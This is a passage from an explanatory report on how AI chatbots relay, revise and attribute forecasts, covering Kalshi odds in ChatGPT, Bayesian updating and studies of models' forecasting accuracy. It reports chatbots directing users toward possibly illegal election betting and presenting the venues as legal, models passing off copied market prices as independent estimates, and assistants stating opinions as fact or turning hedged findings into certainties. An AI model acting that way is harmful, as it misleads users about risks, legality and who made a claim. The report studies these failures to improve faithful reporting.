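- *Settlement terms.* These define exactly what counts as "yes". In a football semifinal, "France wins within 90 minutes" and "France reaches the final" are different events, because a team can also go through after extra time or on penalties. The second is always at least as likely as the first.

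### Odds inside a chatbot

These details matter more now that chatbots show market odds directly. In July 2026, OpenAI began displaying Kalshi's odds in ChatGPT for some searches about the men's World Cup. When reporters at DeFi Rate, a site that covers prediction markets, searched for the semifinal between France and Spain, ChatGPT showed France with a 59% chance of advancing and Spain with 41% (*OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results*). Spain advanced, but that doesn't show the odds were wrong, because outcomes with a 41% chance happen often.

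The card showing Kalshi's World Cup odds in ChatGPT was labeled "Source: Kalshi". Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* that the card had no link to the market and that users could not bet through ChatGPT. The label names the source, but it doesn't tell readers when Kalshi recorded the price or how much money was behind it. Without a link, readers have to find the market themselves to check. A later version of OpenAI's help page, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, doesn't mention Kalshi, but it warns that search results can be outdated and advises users to check when a source was published.

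There is a strong case for using live odds to avoid stale forecasts. A model with a price feed doesn't have to repeat a probability from its training data, every price has an exact time, and the people who set it had money at stake. People also seem to want prices as information. Fortune (2026) reported, after a call with Kalshi, that roughly 75% of the company's visitors don't trade.

Dellinger (2026), in *Kalshi Odds in ChatGPT is the Peanut Butter and Chocolate of Things*, argues that the data have little use except for betting. Fortune's figure counts against that, although it appears to come from Kalshi. Dellinger also cites a study in which about 70% of Polymarket accounts had lost money overall. Those losses are a good reason not to encourage betting, but they don't make the prices inaccurate. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe mention research that linked a small group of skilled traders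 to more accurate prices, so a market's prices can inform readers even if most of its customers lose money.

Dellinger's concern about commercial ties is harder to answer. Neither company had publicly announced the arrangement, and nothing in the results showed whether Kalshi had paid for the placement. A reader can't tell whether ChatGPT showed Kalshi's odds because they were the best forecast available or because the companies had a deal. The World Cup was also an unusually favorable test, because trading was heavy and the outcomes were simple. The same card showing odds from a contract with 47 trades would look just as authoritative.

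Odds can also lead people to bet. In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) told five leading chatbots, ten times each, that they lived in Austin and wanted to bet $100 on the Texas Senate race, then asked for the odds and where to place the bet. In 48 of the 50 trials, the chatbot directed them to a venue such as Kalshi or Polymarket, and in 37 it presented the venue as legal.

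Texas law makes betting on elections a crime. Whether federal law overrides such bans for prediction markets is in dispute, and courts have disagreed in related cases about sports. All of the chatbots mentioned the ban when the researchers asked directly, but fewer than half of the answers about the bet mentioned it. The researchers had asked where to bet, so the study doesn't show that chatbots send people who only want a forecast to betting sites.

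Linking to a market creates a conflict, because readers can bet on the same page where they check the price. If the user wants only a forecast, the model can name the market, the exact contract and the time of the price, and omit the link if betting may be illegal where the user is. The World Cup card could have read (the time is invented): "Kalshi, 13 July, 3:10 p.m. Eastern: 59% that France reaches the final, including extra time and penalties." The time is useful even with a live feed, since the user may reread the answer the next day. If the developer has a commercial arrangement with the market, the answer should disclose it.

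### When a survey, a market and an agency disagree

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a user asks, "Will there be a recession next year?" The model finds three forecasts for the user's country, all invented for this example.

| | Survey of 40 economists | Prediction market | Central bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Median of 35% | 22 cents | Growth of 0.8% |
| Event | A recession that starts within 12 months | Two quarters in a row of falling output, both in 2027 | Total growth in 2027 |
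| Information date | 6 November | 5 December, 10 a.m. | 12 November |
| Other details | Middle half of answers from 20% to 50% | 60 trades so far | No probability of recession |

The central bank gave a central estimate of growth, not a probability, so treating its forecast as a 0% chance of recession and averaging the three numbers to get 19% would misread it. If the bank's forecasts typically miss by about one percentage point (a standard deviation of 1, with errors that follow a bell curve), a forecast of 0.8% growth still leaves about a 21% chance that output falls over the year. The forecast is therefore compatible with a substantial risk of recession, although the chance of one isn't necessarily 21%, because output can fall for two quarters in a year that ends with growth.

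The survey and the market don't match exactly either. A recession that began in December 2026 would count in the survey, but would count in the market only if output also fell in two consecutive quarters of 2027. The survey doesn't define a recession, so some economists may have had a milder slump in mind. The forecasts also have different dates. If the central bank unexpectedly cut interest rates on 20 November, only the market price, of the three forecasts, could reflect the cut. The gap between 35% and 22% may therefore come from the wording, the news or a real difference of opinion, and the model can't tell how much comes from each.

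A good answer would keep the forecasts separate:

"It's possible, but the two probabilities I found are both below 50%. This morning, a prediction market implied about a 22% chance of two consecutive quarters of falling output in 2027, based on only 60 trades. In early November, before the interest rate cut, the median forecast from 40 economists was a 35% chance of a recession starting within a year, though their answers varied widely. The central bank, also before the cut, projected growth of 0.8% for 2027 but gave no probability of recession. These forecasts cover different events and periods, so they aren't directly comparable."

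If the user wants a single number, the model can offer the 22%, because its period matches "next year" and it is the only forecast made after the rate cut. The model should still mention the light trading. An average would make sense if several forecasters had answered the same question at about the same time, but the model should label it as its own estimate.

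## Deciding whether to add the model's own update

Suppose that on 5 March 2026 a political scientist gave a railway bill a 30% chance of passing in a parliamentary vote set for 20 January 2027. On 1 December the Farmers' Party, which had opposed the bill, announced that it would vote in favour. The political scientist hasn't commented since March. On 5 December a user asks a model whether the bill will pass. The model could follow one of three policies.

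| Policy | What the model tells the user |
|---|---|
| Relay only | "On 5 March, a political scientist gave the bill a 30% chance of passing." |
| Relay and list the news | The same, plus: "On 1 December the Farmers' Party, which had opposed the bill, said it would vote for it." |
| Relay and revise | Both of the above, plus: "My own rough estimate is now about 55%. I found no newer figure from the political scientist." |

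Relaying the forecast without an update is the easiest policy to check, and it can't attribute to the forecaster something they didn't say. It is also the right policy if the user wants to know what the political scientist predicted. But this user wants to know whether the bill will pass, and 30% is probably too low.

Listing the news gives the user facts that anyone can check, but it leaves them the hardest part, which is working out how those facts change the forecast. They may have no idea how much one party's votes matter. The choice of events can also bias the answer. If the model mentions the Farmers' Party but omits two government members who have since turned against the bill, it has in effect revised the forecast without telling the user.

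Revising gives the user a number that reflects the news. But the number may be wrong, and the user may remember it as the political scientist's. "Experts now give the bill a 55% chance" would give the number false authority, because no expert gave it. If many people rely on the same model, they may also share its errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence on forecasters, a single source that many people consult privately, and notes that shared errors make combined forecasts less accurate.

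### Deferring to a forecaster who hasn't seen the news

In 1988 the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that treating someone as an expert on a question means adopting whatever probability that person gives. If all you know is that the weather service gives a 70% chance of rain, you should also give rain a 70% chance. This rule fails if you know something the expert doesn't, such as that it is already raining outside your window.

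Ned Hall, in *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004), distinguished two reasons to defer to an expert. A "database expert" has more information than you do, while an "analyst expert" is better at judging what a given piece of information implies. You can adopt a database expert's probability directly if the expert knows everything relevant that you know. If you are deferring to an analyst expert, you need the probability they would give in light of your evidence. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), proposed a similar rule for an adviser whose judgment you trust completely, which is to believe what you expect the adviser would believe if they had your extra evidence.

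In March, the political scientist was probably both kinds of expert, with contacts in every party and long experience of such votes. In December, the political scientist may still know more about the situation in March, but the model has nine months of news that the forecast doesn't include. The model should therefore start from 30% and estimate what the political scientist would have said if the Farmers' Party had already changed sides.

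Some forecasters say in advance how their forecast would change if circumstances did. If the March article included "50% if the Farmers' Party comes round", the model can relay that figure and doesn't need its own. An agency's scenarios can serve the same purpose. If a central bank published a scenario for doubled oil prices, and prices have since doubled, that scenario is now a better guide than the bank's main forecast.

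More often, the forecaster published a single number, and the model has to judge how much the news should change it, which is no longer deferring. The model also has to make that judgment without access to what the forecaster knew privately. If party officials told the political scientist in March that they would eventually support the bill, the political scientist already expected the announcement that the model is treating as new information.

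### Working out the update

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the news is if the event will happen than if it won't. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. Suppose the Farmers' Party's announcement is three times as likely if the bill will pass as if it will fail. Multiplying the old odds by 3 gives new odds of 9 to 7, which is a probability of 9/16, or about 56%.

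| Likelihood ratio | Updated probability, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 1 (the news tells us nothing) | 30% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 5 | 68% |

A model rarely knows the ratio exactly. If any value from 2 to 5 is plausible, it should give a range of about 45–70% instead of 56%. This vote has a fixed date, so the passage of time alone doesn't lower its probability. For an event that could happen on any day, the model would first apply the constant-rate correction for the time that has passed since the forecast.

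The calculation is valid only if the original forecast didn't already include the news. If the political scientist knew in March that the Farmers' Party would change sides, the figure stays at 30%. Their odds before learning this would have been 1 to 7, or 12.5%, and the news would have raised them to 3 to 7, or 30%. A model that multiplies the odds by three again counts the same news twice and gets 56%. To avoid this, the model should compare the date of the news with the forecast's information date and check whether the forecaster's reasoning mentions the news.

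Duplicate reports cause the same error. If the model reads two articles about the announcement and treats them as separate evidence, it multiplies by three twice and reaches 79%.

News that the forecaster expected should change the forecast only slightly. Suppose the political scientist gave the bill a 30% chance of passing and thought the announcement was 90% likely. In 100 such cases, the announcement would come in 90 and the bill would pass in 30. Even if the bill never passed without the announcement, it would pass in 30 of the 90 cases with one, so the news can raise the forecast to 33% at most.

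A correct formula can still produce a bad forecast, because the model has to estimate the likelihood ratio. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system in which a model revises its probability and a written summary of the evidence at each step. Its forecasts were more accurate than those calculated from the model's own likelihood estimates. The formula may be more useful as a check. For example, moving from 30% to 90% implies a likelihood ratio of 21, which is hard to justify from one party's announcement.

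### Whether models change their forecasts by the right amount

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) compares models with human forecasters. Its test, EvolveCast, uses 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 forecasts. When a user commented on a question, the researchers searched for news from the previous week and chose the article that best matched the comment. This gave them 1,613 pairs of questions and articles.

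Each model gave one probability as of the day the question opened and another as of the day of the news, with the news item in the prompt. The researchers compared the change between the two with the change in Metaculus's combined forecast. They didn't score the models against the outcome, because that would reward a model for jumping to 100% on a weak hint if the event later happened.

Yuan and colleagues tested six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When the models stated their confidence in words, they matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or none) in only 22–35% of cases, compared with a third for random guessing. The researchers concluded that the updates were often inconsistent or too small. One model's score rose from 34% to 49% when it was asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, so its probabilities don't seem to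 have reflected everything it could infer from the news. Giving models all the earlier news didn't reliably help, and neither did showing them the human forecast.

The evidence that models react too little is weaker than it seems. In the main test, a model saw a single news item, while the crowd's forecast could reflect everything since the question opened. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a change of three percentage points. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) points out that the study measured errors and agreement on direction but didn't directly compare the size of the models' changes with the crowd's.

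Jhang tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday situations instead of forecasts. Each model gave the probability of a statement before and after reading a sentence that human annotators had judged to strengthen or weaken it. In all 15 setups, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them, the probabilities moved 2 to 9 points less when the new sentence began with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". The annotators recorded only the direction, so the study can't show whether the changes were the right size.

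The best evidence on forecasts comes from *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had 12 models forecast 230 Polymarket events at several past dates, using only news published by each date. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the squared gap between the probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. Forecasts made during the first third of an event's duration averaged 0.670, and those made during the final third averaged 0.606. Scores improved about ten times as much between dates with the most new evidence as between dates with the least. When the models could not search, their scores hardly changed.

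The market improved more, from 0.597 to 0.438. That might mean the models updated too little, but traders could also use information that was missing from the news archive. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), by contrast, models choosing laboratory experiments updated more than the new data justified. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by making every update larger, and would have to base the correction on the model's past forecasts on similar questions.

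### How much evidence lies behind a probability

Two forecasts of 30% can deserve very different treatment when news arrives. Suppose one engineer says a rocket has a 30% chance of failing on its next launch, after 2 failures in 8 launches. Another says the same of a different rocket, after 29 failures in 98. Both figures follow from a standard formula, which treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start:

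chance of failure = (failures + 1) ÷ (launches + 2)

If each rocket then fails twice in a row, the first forecast rises to 5/12, or 42%, and the second to 32/102, or 31%. The two failures multiply the odds by about 1.67 in the first case and 1.07 in the second. A model given only the 30% figure can't determine which multiplier applies.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models keep track of how much evidence a belief rests on. They told models about 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, and then added 16 new tosses. From how much the model's belief changed, they calculated how many new tosses its earlier belief was worth. The right answer is 64 in both cases. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the earlier belief was worth 20 to 53 tosses when models saw the list and 9 to 151 when they saw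 the count. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The errors nearly disappeared when models reasoned first and wrote down the totals. The three models that Li and colleagues tested this way gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a list or a count. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the count only 55–73% of the weight it gave the list.

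Few forecasts rest on a simple count, so these figures don't carry over directly. But if a forecast comes with a sample size or a number of past cases, the model should keep that information with the probability and write it out before updating. A note that contains only "expert forecast: 30%" leaves out what the model needs to judge how far the news should move the probability.

### How good AI forecasters have become

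Models used to be much worse forecasters than the people they quoted, and this was the strongest reason for them to relay forecasts without adding their own update. They are no longer much worse on standard sets of questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running test that combines questions from forecasting platforms with questions about data such as share prices. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

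But the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in defending them.

Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question that summer, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point gap could easily be chance, but four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place in a separate contest, the Metaculus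 Cup, on 20 August.

These results weaken the case for only relaying the forecast, especially when it is old. The political scientist's 30% estimate reflects no news from after March. If a good AI system can match top forecasters who have the same news, it should usually do better than a good forecaster whose information is nine months old.

The systems at the top of these rankings are mostly specialized, though. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, runs many searches and combines the forecasts of several models. A chatbot that adds a percentage at the end of an answer has done much less work. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems and will match top humans by the end of 2026. The gap can be much larger without search. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models that answered from memory had Brier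 scores 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as those of market prices on the day the models' training data ended.

Alexander also identifies two kinds of question on which AI forecasters may still be weak. One is conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. A model that revises someone's forecast is also answering a conditional question, because it has to estimate what the forecaster would say given the news.

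Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If a user asks when AI will outperform most professionals, the model should therefore give the panel's forecast and the newer evidence, but adding its own date would help little. The rankings also depend mostly on questions that resolve within months, so they are weak evidence about forecasts for 2050.

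### When the model's "own" estimate is a copy

Paleka and colleagues warn that comparisons between models and human forecasters can be circular, because the human forecasts may be in the model's training data or search results. A model that finds the market price and repeats it will match the market without any forecasting skill.

ForecastBench shows how much seeing a price can help. For questions from forecasting platforms, it gives participants the price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares scores with and without this figure, on a scale where higher is better and always answering 50% earns a score of 50.

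| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models gained about 16 points from seeing the price and would have gained more by copying it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than copying the price would have. In a stricter comparison with the price on the day the forecasts were due, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

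These scores don't prove that any particular system copied the market prices. Two forecasters can agree because they have read the same news, and the superforecasters saw the prices too. But there are signs of copying. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market. In one of its explanations, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

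A model can copy someone else's forecast without harm if the user knows it did, but otherwise the user may count one forecast as two. Suppose a market gives 80%, and the model adds that its own estimate is also 80%. If the two used entirely separate evidence and each started from even odds, together they would justify odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the model took its figure from the market, the right answer is still 80%. A model that has seen the market price should therefore write "the market gives 80%, and I found no reason to change that" rather than present its agreement as confirmation.

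### Combining the model's forecast with someone else's

A model can improve a more accurate forecaster's prediction if that prediction tends to be too low when the model's is higher and too high when the model's is lower. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested this on 4,974 resolved questions that already had an outside forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Four open models made their own forecasts without searching or seeing the outside one. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the outside forecast's. Yet a combination of the outside forecast and the models' forecasts, with weights learned from earlier questions, scored 3.35% better than the outside forecast alone.

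For a single model, the combination works like this:

combined forecast = outside forecast + weight × (model's forecast − outside forecast)

In one of the paper's examples, a market gives a 70% chance of an interest rate cut and a model gives 55%. The models' combined weight averaged about 0.20 on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, which would lower the forecast to 67%. It averaged 0.03 on the quarter with the most participants, which would leave the forecast at almost 70%. So a model has more to add when a market has few participants. On Polymarket, the gain from adding the models' forecasts was too small to distinguish from zero.

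The benefit roughly halved when the models saw the outside forecast before making their own. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studied markets on which words would come up in companies' earnings calls, found that models were better calibrated when they treated the market probability as a baseline to evaluate. The two results are compatible, because seeing the price can improve a model's forecast while making it less useful to combine that forecast with the price. A developer who wants to combine them should have the model forecast first, without seeing the price.

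Tiwari and colleagues' result needs confirmation. In a later test on 1,173 new questions, the gain was similar in size but could have been due to chance. The models were also fairly old, and a newer model with search might deserve more weight.

Their method also assumes that both forecasts are current. If the model's December estimate for the railway bill is 60%, averaging it with the March forecast gives 45%, which is probably too low because the March forecast doesn't account for the Farmers' Party. The model should first update the old forecast for the news, or use it only as background.

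### Choosing a policy

When a forecast is old and the user wants to know what to expect, the best default is to relay it and list the relevant news since it was made. This corrects the main weakness of relaying the forecast alone, and it doesn't depend on the model's skill with probabilities. Relaying the forecast alone is enough when the user asks what someone predicted, or when the forecast is a minutes-old price from a busy market, because a model has little to add to such a price.

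The model should add its own estimate if the user asks for one or needs a number for a decision, provided that it has searched for recent news and the question is of a kind that AI systems forecast well. It should say which forecast it started from and what changed the number. For the railway bill, it could write:

"On 5 March, a political scientist gave the bill a 30% chance of passing. On 1 December, the Farmers' Party, which had opposed the bill, said it would vote for it. Adjusting the 30% for that change, I'd put the chance at roughly 45–70%. That range is my estimate, not the political scientist's, and it would be too high if the March forecast already assumed the party's support."

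## Reporting the source, dates, probability and conditions faithfully

A model that relays a forecast usually uses fewer words than the forecaster did. A careless restatement of the railway bill forecast would be "The bill could well fail." That leaves out the political scientist, the date and the 30%, so the user can't tell how old the forecast is, look for a newer one or judge how much doubt remains.

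### What a relayed forecast must keep

A complete restatement has six parts. The table illustrates them with the IMF's October forecast for 2027 growth and includes a rule for answers limited to one line.

| What to keep | In the IMF's forecast | In a one-line answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | The IMF | Always keep |
| When | Issued 13 October 2026, with information from late August or September | Keep one date; the month is enough here |
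| What exactly | Growth of the world economy, weighting countries by what their income can buy | Keep "world growth"; the weighting can go |
| By when | The calendar year 2027 | Always keep |
| Probability or range | 3.4%, a central forecast | Always keep the figure |
| Assumptions | Shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March | Keep if the assumption could fail and the figure depends on it |

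A model could answer in one line, "In October, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.4% in 2027, assuming that shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March." For the 2026 forecast, it can leave out the assumption and write, "In October, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% this year." By 5 December, events in the strait next March can hardly change growth in 2026.

If the model has room for only one date, it should normally give the information date, because that shows what the forecaster could have known. For a market price, it should give the hour as well as the day. It should also replace relative dates, such as "next quarter", with actual ones, since the phrase may mean a different quarter to the user than it did to the forecaster.

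The model can shorten the description of an event if the short and long versions would come true in the same circumstances. "AI will outperform most professionals" is not an accurate summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's question, because AI could do that without reaching the question's threshold, the top 10%.

A model should report a figure in the form the forecaster gave it. If the forecast is a range, the model should give both ends, because a midpoint looks more precise than the forecaster's claim. If the figure is the median of a survey, a one-line answer can leave out the spread of responses but should still call the figure a median. If the forecaster gave no probability, the model shouldn't add one. For example, Geoffrey Hinton gave a range of 2028–2030 with no probability, so "Hinton thinks human-level AI will probably arrive by 2030" wrongly adds the word "probably".

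Conditions take the most judgment to report. When a forecaster describes what would happen *if* something else happened, as in a central bank's scenario for doubled oil prices, the model should always include the condition. A short answer can leave out background assumptions, which the forecaster expects to hold, when they are unlikely to fail or when their failure would barely change the result. The model should also check whether the condition has since been met, and say so if it has. If the condition has failed, the forecast no longer applies.

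A short answer can leave out other details, namely the number of respondents, the method and the second date, and the model can give them if the user asks. If even one line is too long, as in a phone notification, it is better to leave out the forecast and link to it than to send the number alone.

### When an opinion loses its owner

The forecaster's name is the worst part to lose, because without it the user can't find the original forecast and recover the rest. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) found that chatbots often lose it when they answer questions about a set of documents. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, from very broad to very specific, of ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents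 and cites them. They gave each tool 10, 100 or, if it could take that many, all 300 documents.

One of the researchers read the answers sentence by sentence and marked whatever the documents didn't support. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. In most of these errors, the tools added descriptions of the documents that had no basis in the text, such as an article's intended audience, or stated attributed opinions as fact, rather than inventing names or numbers. One answer presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as undisputed. Other answers kept some of the caution with a phrase such as "is seen as" but left out who saw it that way.

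The study didn't test forecasts separately, but the same thing could easily happen to a forecast. Suppose a law professor tells the hearing, "I expect the court to strike down the ban." A model might write, "The court is expected to strike down the ban." That wording omits the professor and makes one person's view look like a consensus. If the model has to write "the professor expects", it can't leave the forecaster out.

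The study is too small to give a reliable error rate. It covers one subject, and nobody checked the single annotator's judgments. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. According to the methods section, ChatGPT produced 10 answers and the other tools produced 15 each, because ChatGPT accepted only 100 documents. But the results section lists 4 faulty answers out of 10 for Gemini and 6 out of 15 for ChatGPT.

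The Gemini and ChatGPT labels were probably swapped in the results. Hagar and colleagues describe five of the errors as 14% of the total, which implies about 36 errors. They report averages of 4 errors per faulty answer for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. With two faulty NotebookLM answers, those averages give a total of 36 only if Gemini had six faulty answers and ChatGPT had four. Whether or not the labels were swapped, Gemini and ChatGPT each had errors in 40% of their answers, compared with 13% for NotebookLM. NotebookLM's citations may explain its better result, but the tools also differ in other ways.

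A much larger study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, found similar problems in answers about the news (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists rated more than 3,000 answers. The main percentages come from 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions.

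| Problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any of those below, or added opinion | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Confusing opinion with fact | 6% |

The last row most closely matches what Hagar and colleagues found. In one case, Copilot took praise of NATO's security guarantees from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra and presented it as fact.

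Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the other three. In 54% of Gemini's answers, the journalists noted a claim about sources that was wrong or impossible to check. One answer credited several statements to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but none of its five links led there. The questions had asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini may have added the name without using the material. A model could make the same mistake when a user asks "What does the IMF expect?" It should write "the IMF forecast" only after finding the number in an IMF document or in a report that credits the IMF.

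Two of the errors on the news questions were in effect stale forecasts. In May 2025, about six months after the election, Gemini and ChatGPT each gave an answer that treated Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a future possibility. Gemini's answer cited a White House page that had the correct information.

These results describe the free chatbots of mid-2025, and the systems were already improving. When the BBC and EBU compared the BBC's answers with those from a BBC study six months earlier, the share with a significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact had fallen from 12% to 3%. The two rounds used somewhat different methods, which may explain part of the change. The journalists were also judging how chatbots treated their own employers' work, which may have made them strict.

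A current figure would need a new round of the study. The EBU wrote in its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published a 2026 edition.

### When "may" becomes "is"

A model can name the forecaster correctly but leave out the hedges, such as "may", "possibly" and "suggests", that express the forecaster's doubt. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report in which lung disease was one possible explanation for what the scan showed. A small Qwen model's paraphrase presented the disease as the definite cause.

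To find out how often this happens, the researchers measured "certainty distortion", the share of rewritten texts that express more or less certainty than the original. They gave both versions to GPT-5.4 mini without revealing which was the original, and asked which stated the main finding with more certainty. They then repeated each comparison with the order reversed, and counted the pair as unchanged if the model picked a different text each time.

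How certain a statement sounds depends partly on the reader. When 129 people judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with one another only weakly. GPT-5.4 mini matched their average judgment better than a typical person did, so it is a reasonable judge, but some of the changes it counted were slight.

Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. When they paraphrased scientific findings, 38–64% of the results expressed a different level of certainty from the original. When they rewrote the findings as newspaper copy, 44–75% did. The share was lower for the radiology sentences, at 13–38%.

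Most of the models added certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they removed it. But GPT-5.4 nano added and removed certainty about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama 3.3 70B removed it more often than it added it in radiology. Larger models were not reliably better. In newspaper rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of sentences, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

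The figures were lower for whole documents, where the five models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims in scientific abstracts and 2–5% of those in radiology reports. But Belem and colleagues haven't checked the method for whole documents against human judgments as thoroughly.

Two of their other results matter for anyone building a system that relays forecasts:

- *Repeated paraphrasing.* The researchers had each model paraphrase its own output several times. In radiology, Claude Haiku had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A forecast often passes through a press release, a news article and a search summary before it reaches a chatbot, so the model should take the wording from the original.
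- *Decoding.* A language model normally chooses each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Developers can make it always choose the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding and gives more repeatable answers. This setting increased distortion by 9–20%, mostly by adding certainty.

When the researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, distortion fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for newspaper copy. The instruction about certainty made additions and removals about equally common, but roughly two in five sentences still changed. A developer who looked only at the output's average certainty might wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

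The pattern is stronger in longer medical texts. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) marked 9,184 places in 1,200 clinical documents where a doctor had expressed a level of certainty about a condition, such as "possible pneumonia" or "cannot exclude" an embolism. Three models then summarized each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. In half of the runs, the prompt included an instruction to keep uncertain statements uncertain.

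The models often left a condition out altogether. The table covers only the conditions they kept, with the range across the three models.

| Task | Told to keep uncertainty? | Kept the same level | Became definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite for the patient | No | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Rewrite for the patient | Yes | 43–48% | 34–40% |
| Summary for a clinician | No | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for a clinician | Yes | 56–63% | 24–29% |

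The models added extra doubt in only 1–2% of cases. They also did worse when writing for patients, who are less able than doctors to notice that a diagnosis sounds too firm. People who ask a chatbot for an economic forecast are in a similar position.

The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the result. Du and colleagues labeled the documents with a set of rules, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds found that 82% of the labels they checked were right. The scoring was also automatic, so a model that expressed the doubt in an unusual way may have received no credit. The three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, were not the strongest available in 2026.

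Neither study tested forecasts, but "possible pneumonia" resembles a forecast because it is an expert's judgment about something not yet known. The main difference is that many forecasts include a number. Rewriting may be less likely to remove a number than a hedge, since a missing "30%" is easier to notice than a missing "may". No one has tested this, but it is a good reason to copy the number exactly.

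Another clinical result suggests a way to prevent the loss. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked how much certainty a single phrase expressed, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. But when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, it kept the right level in fewer than half of its summaries and rewrites. A system could therefore have the model copy out the six parts of a forecast first, write the answer from that list, and then compare the two. Belem and colleagues also suggest checking each rewrite against its source, though they didn't test this.

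### Why "likely" needs a number

Even a hedge that a model passes on unchanged can mislead, because readers interpret it differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined older psychological studies into a list of 115 expressions of uncertainty, with the average probability people attach to each. But an individual reader's estimate can be far from the average. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, cite decades of research in which people put substantially different numbers on the same word. One reader might take "likely" to mean barely better than even, and another close to certain.

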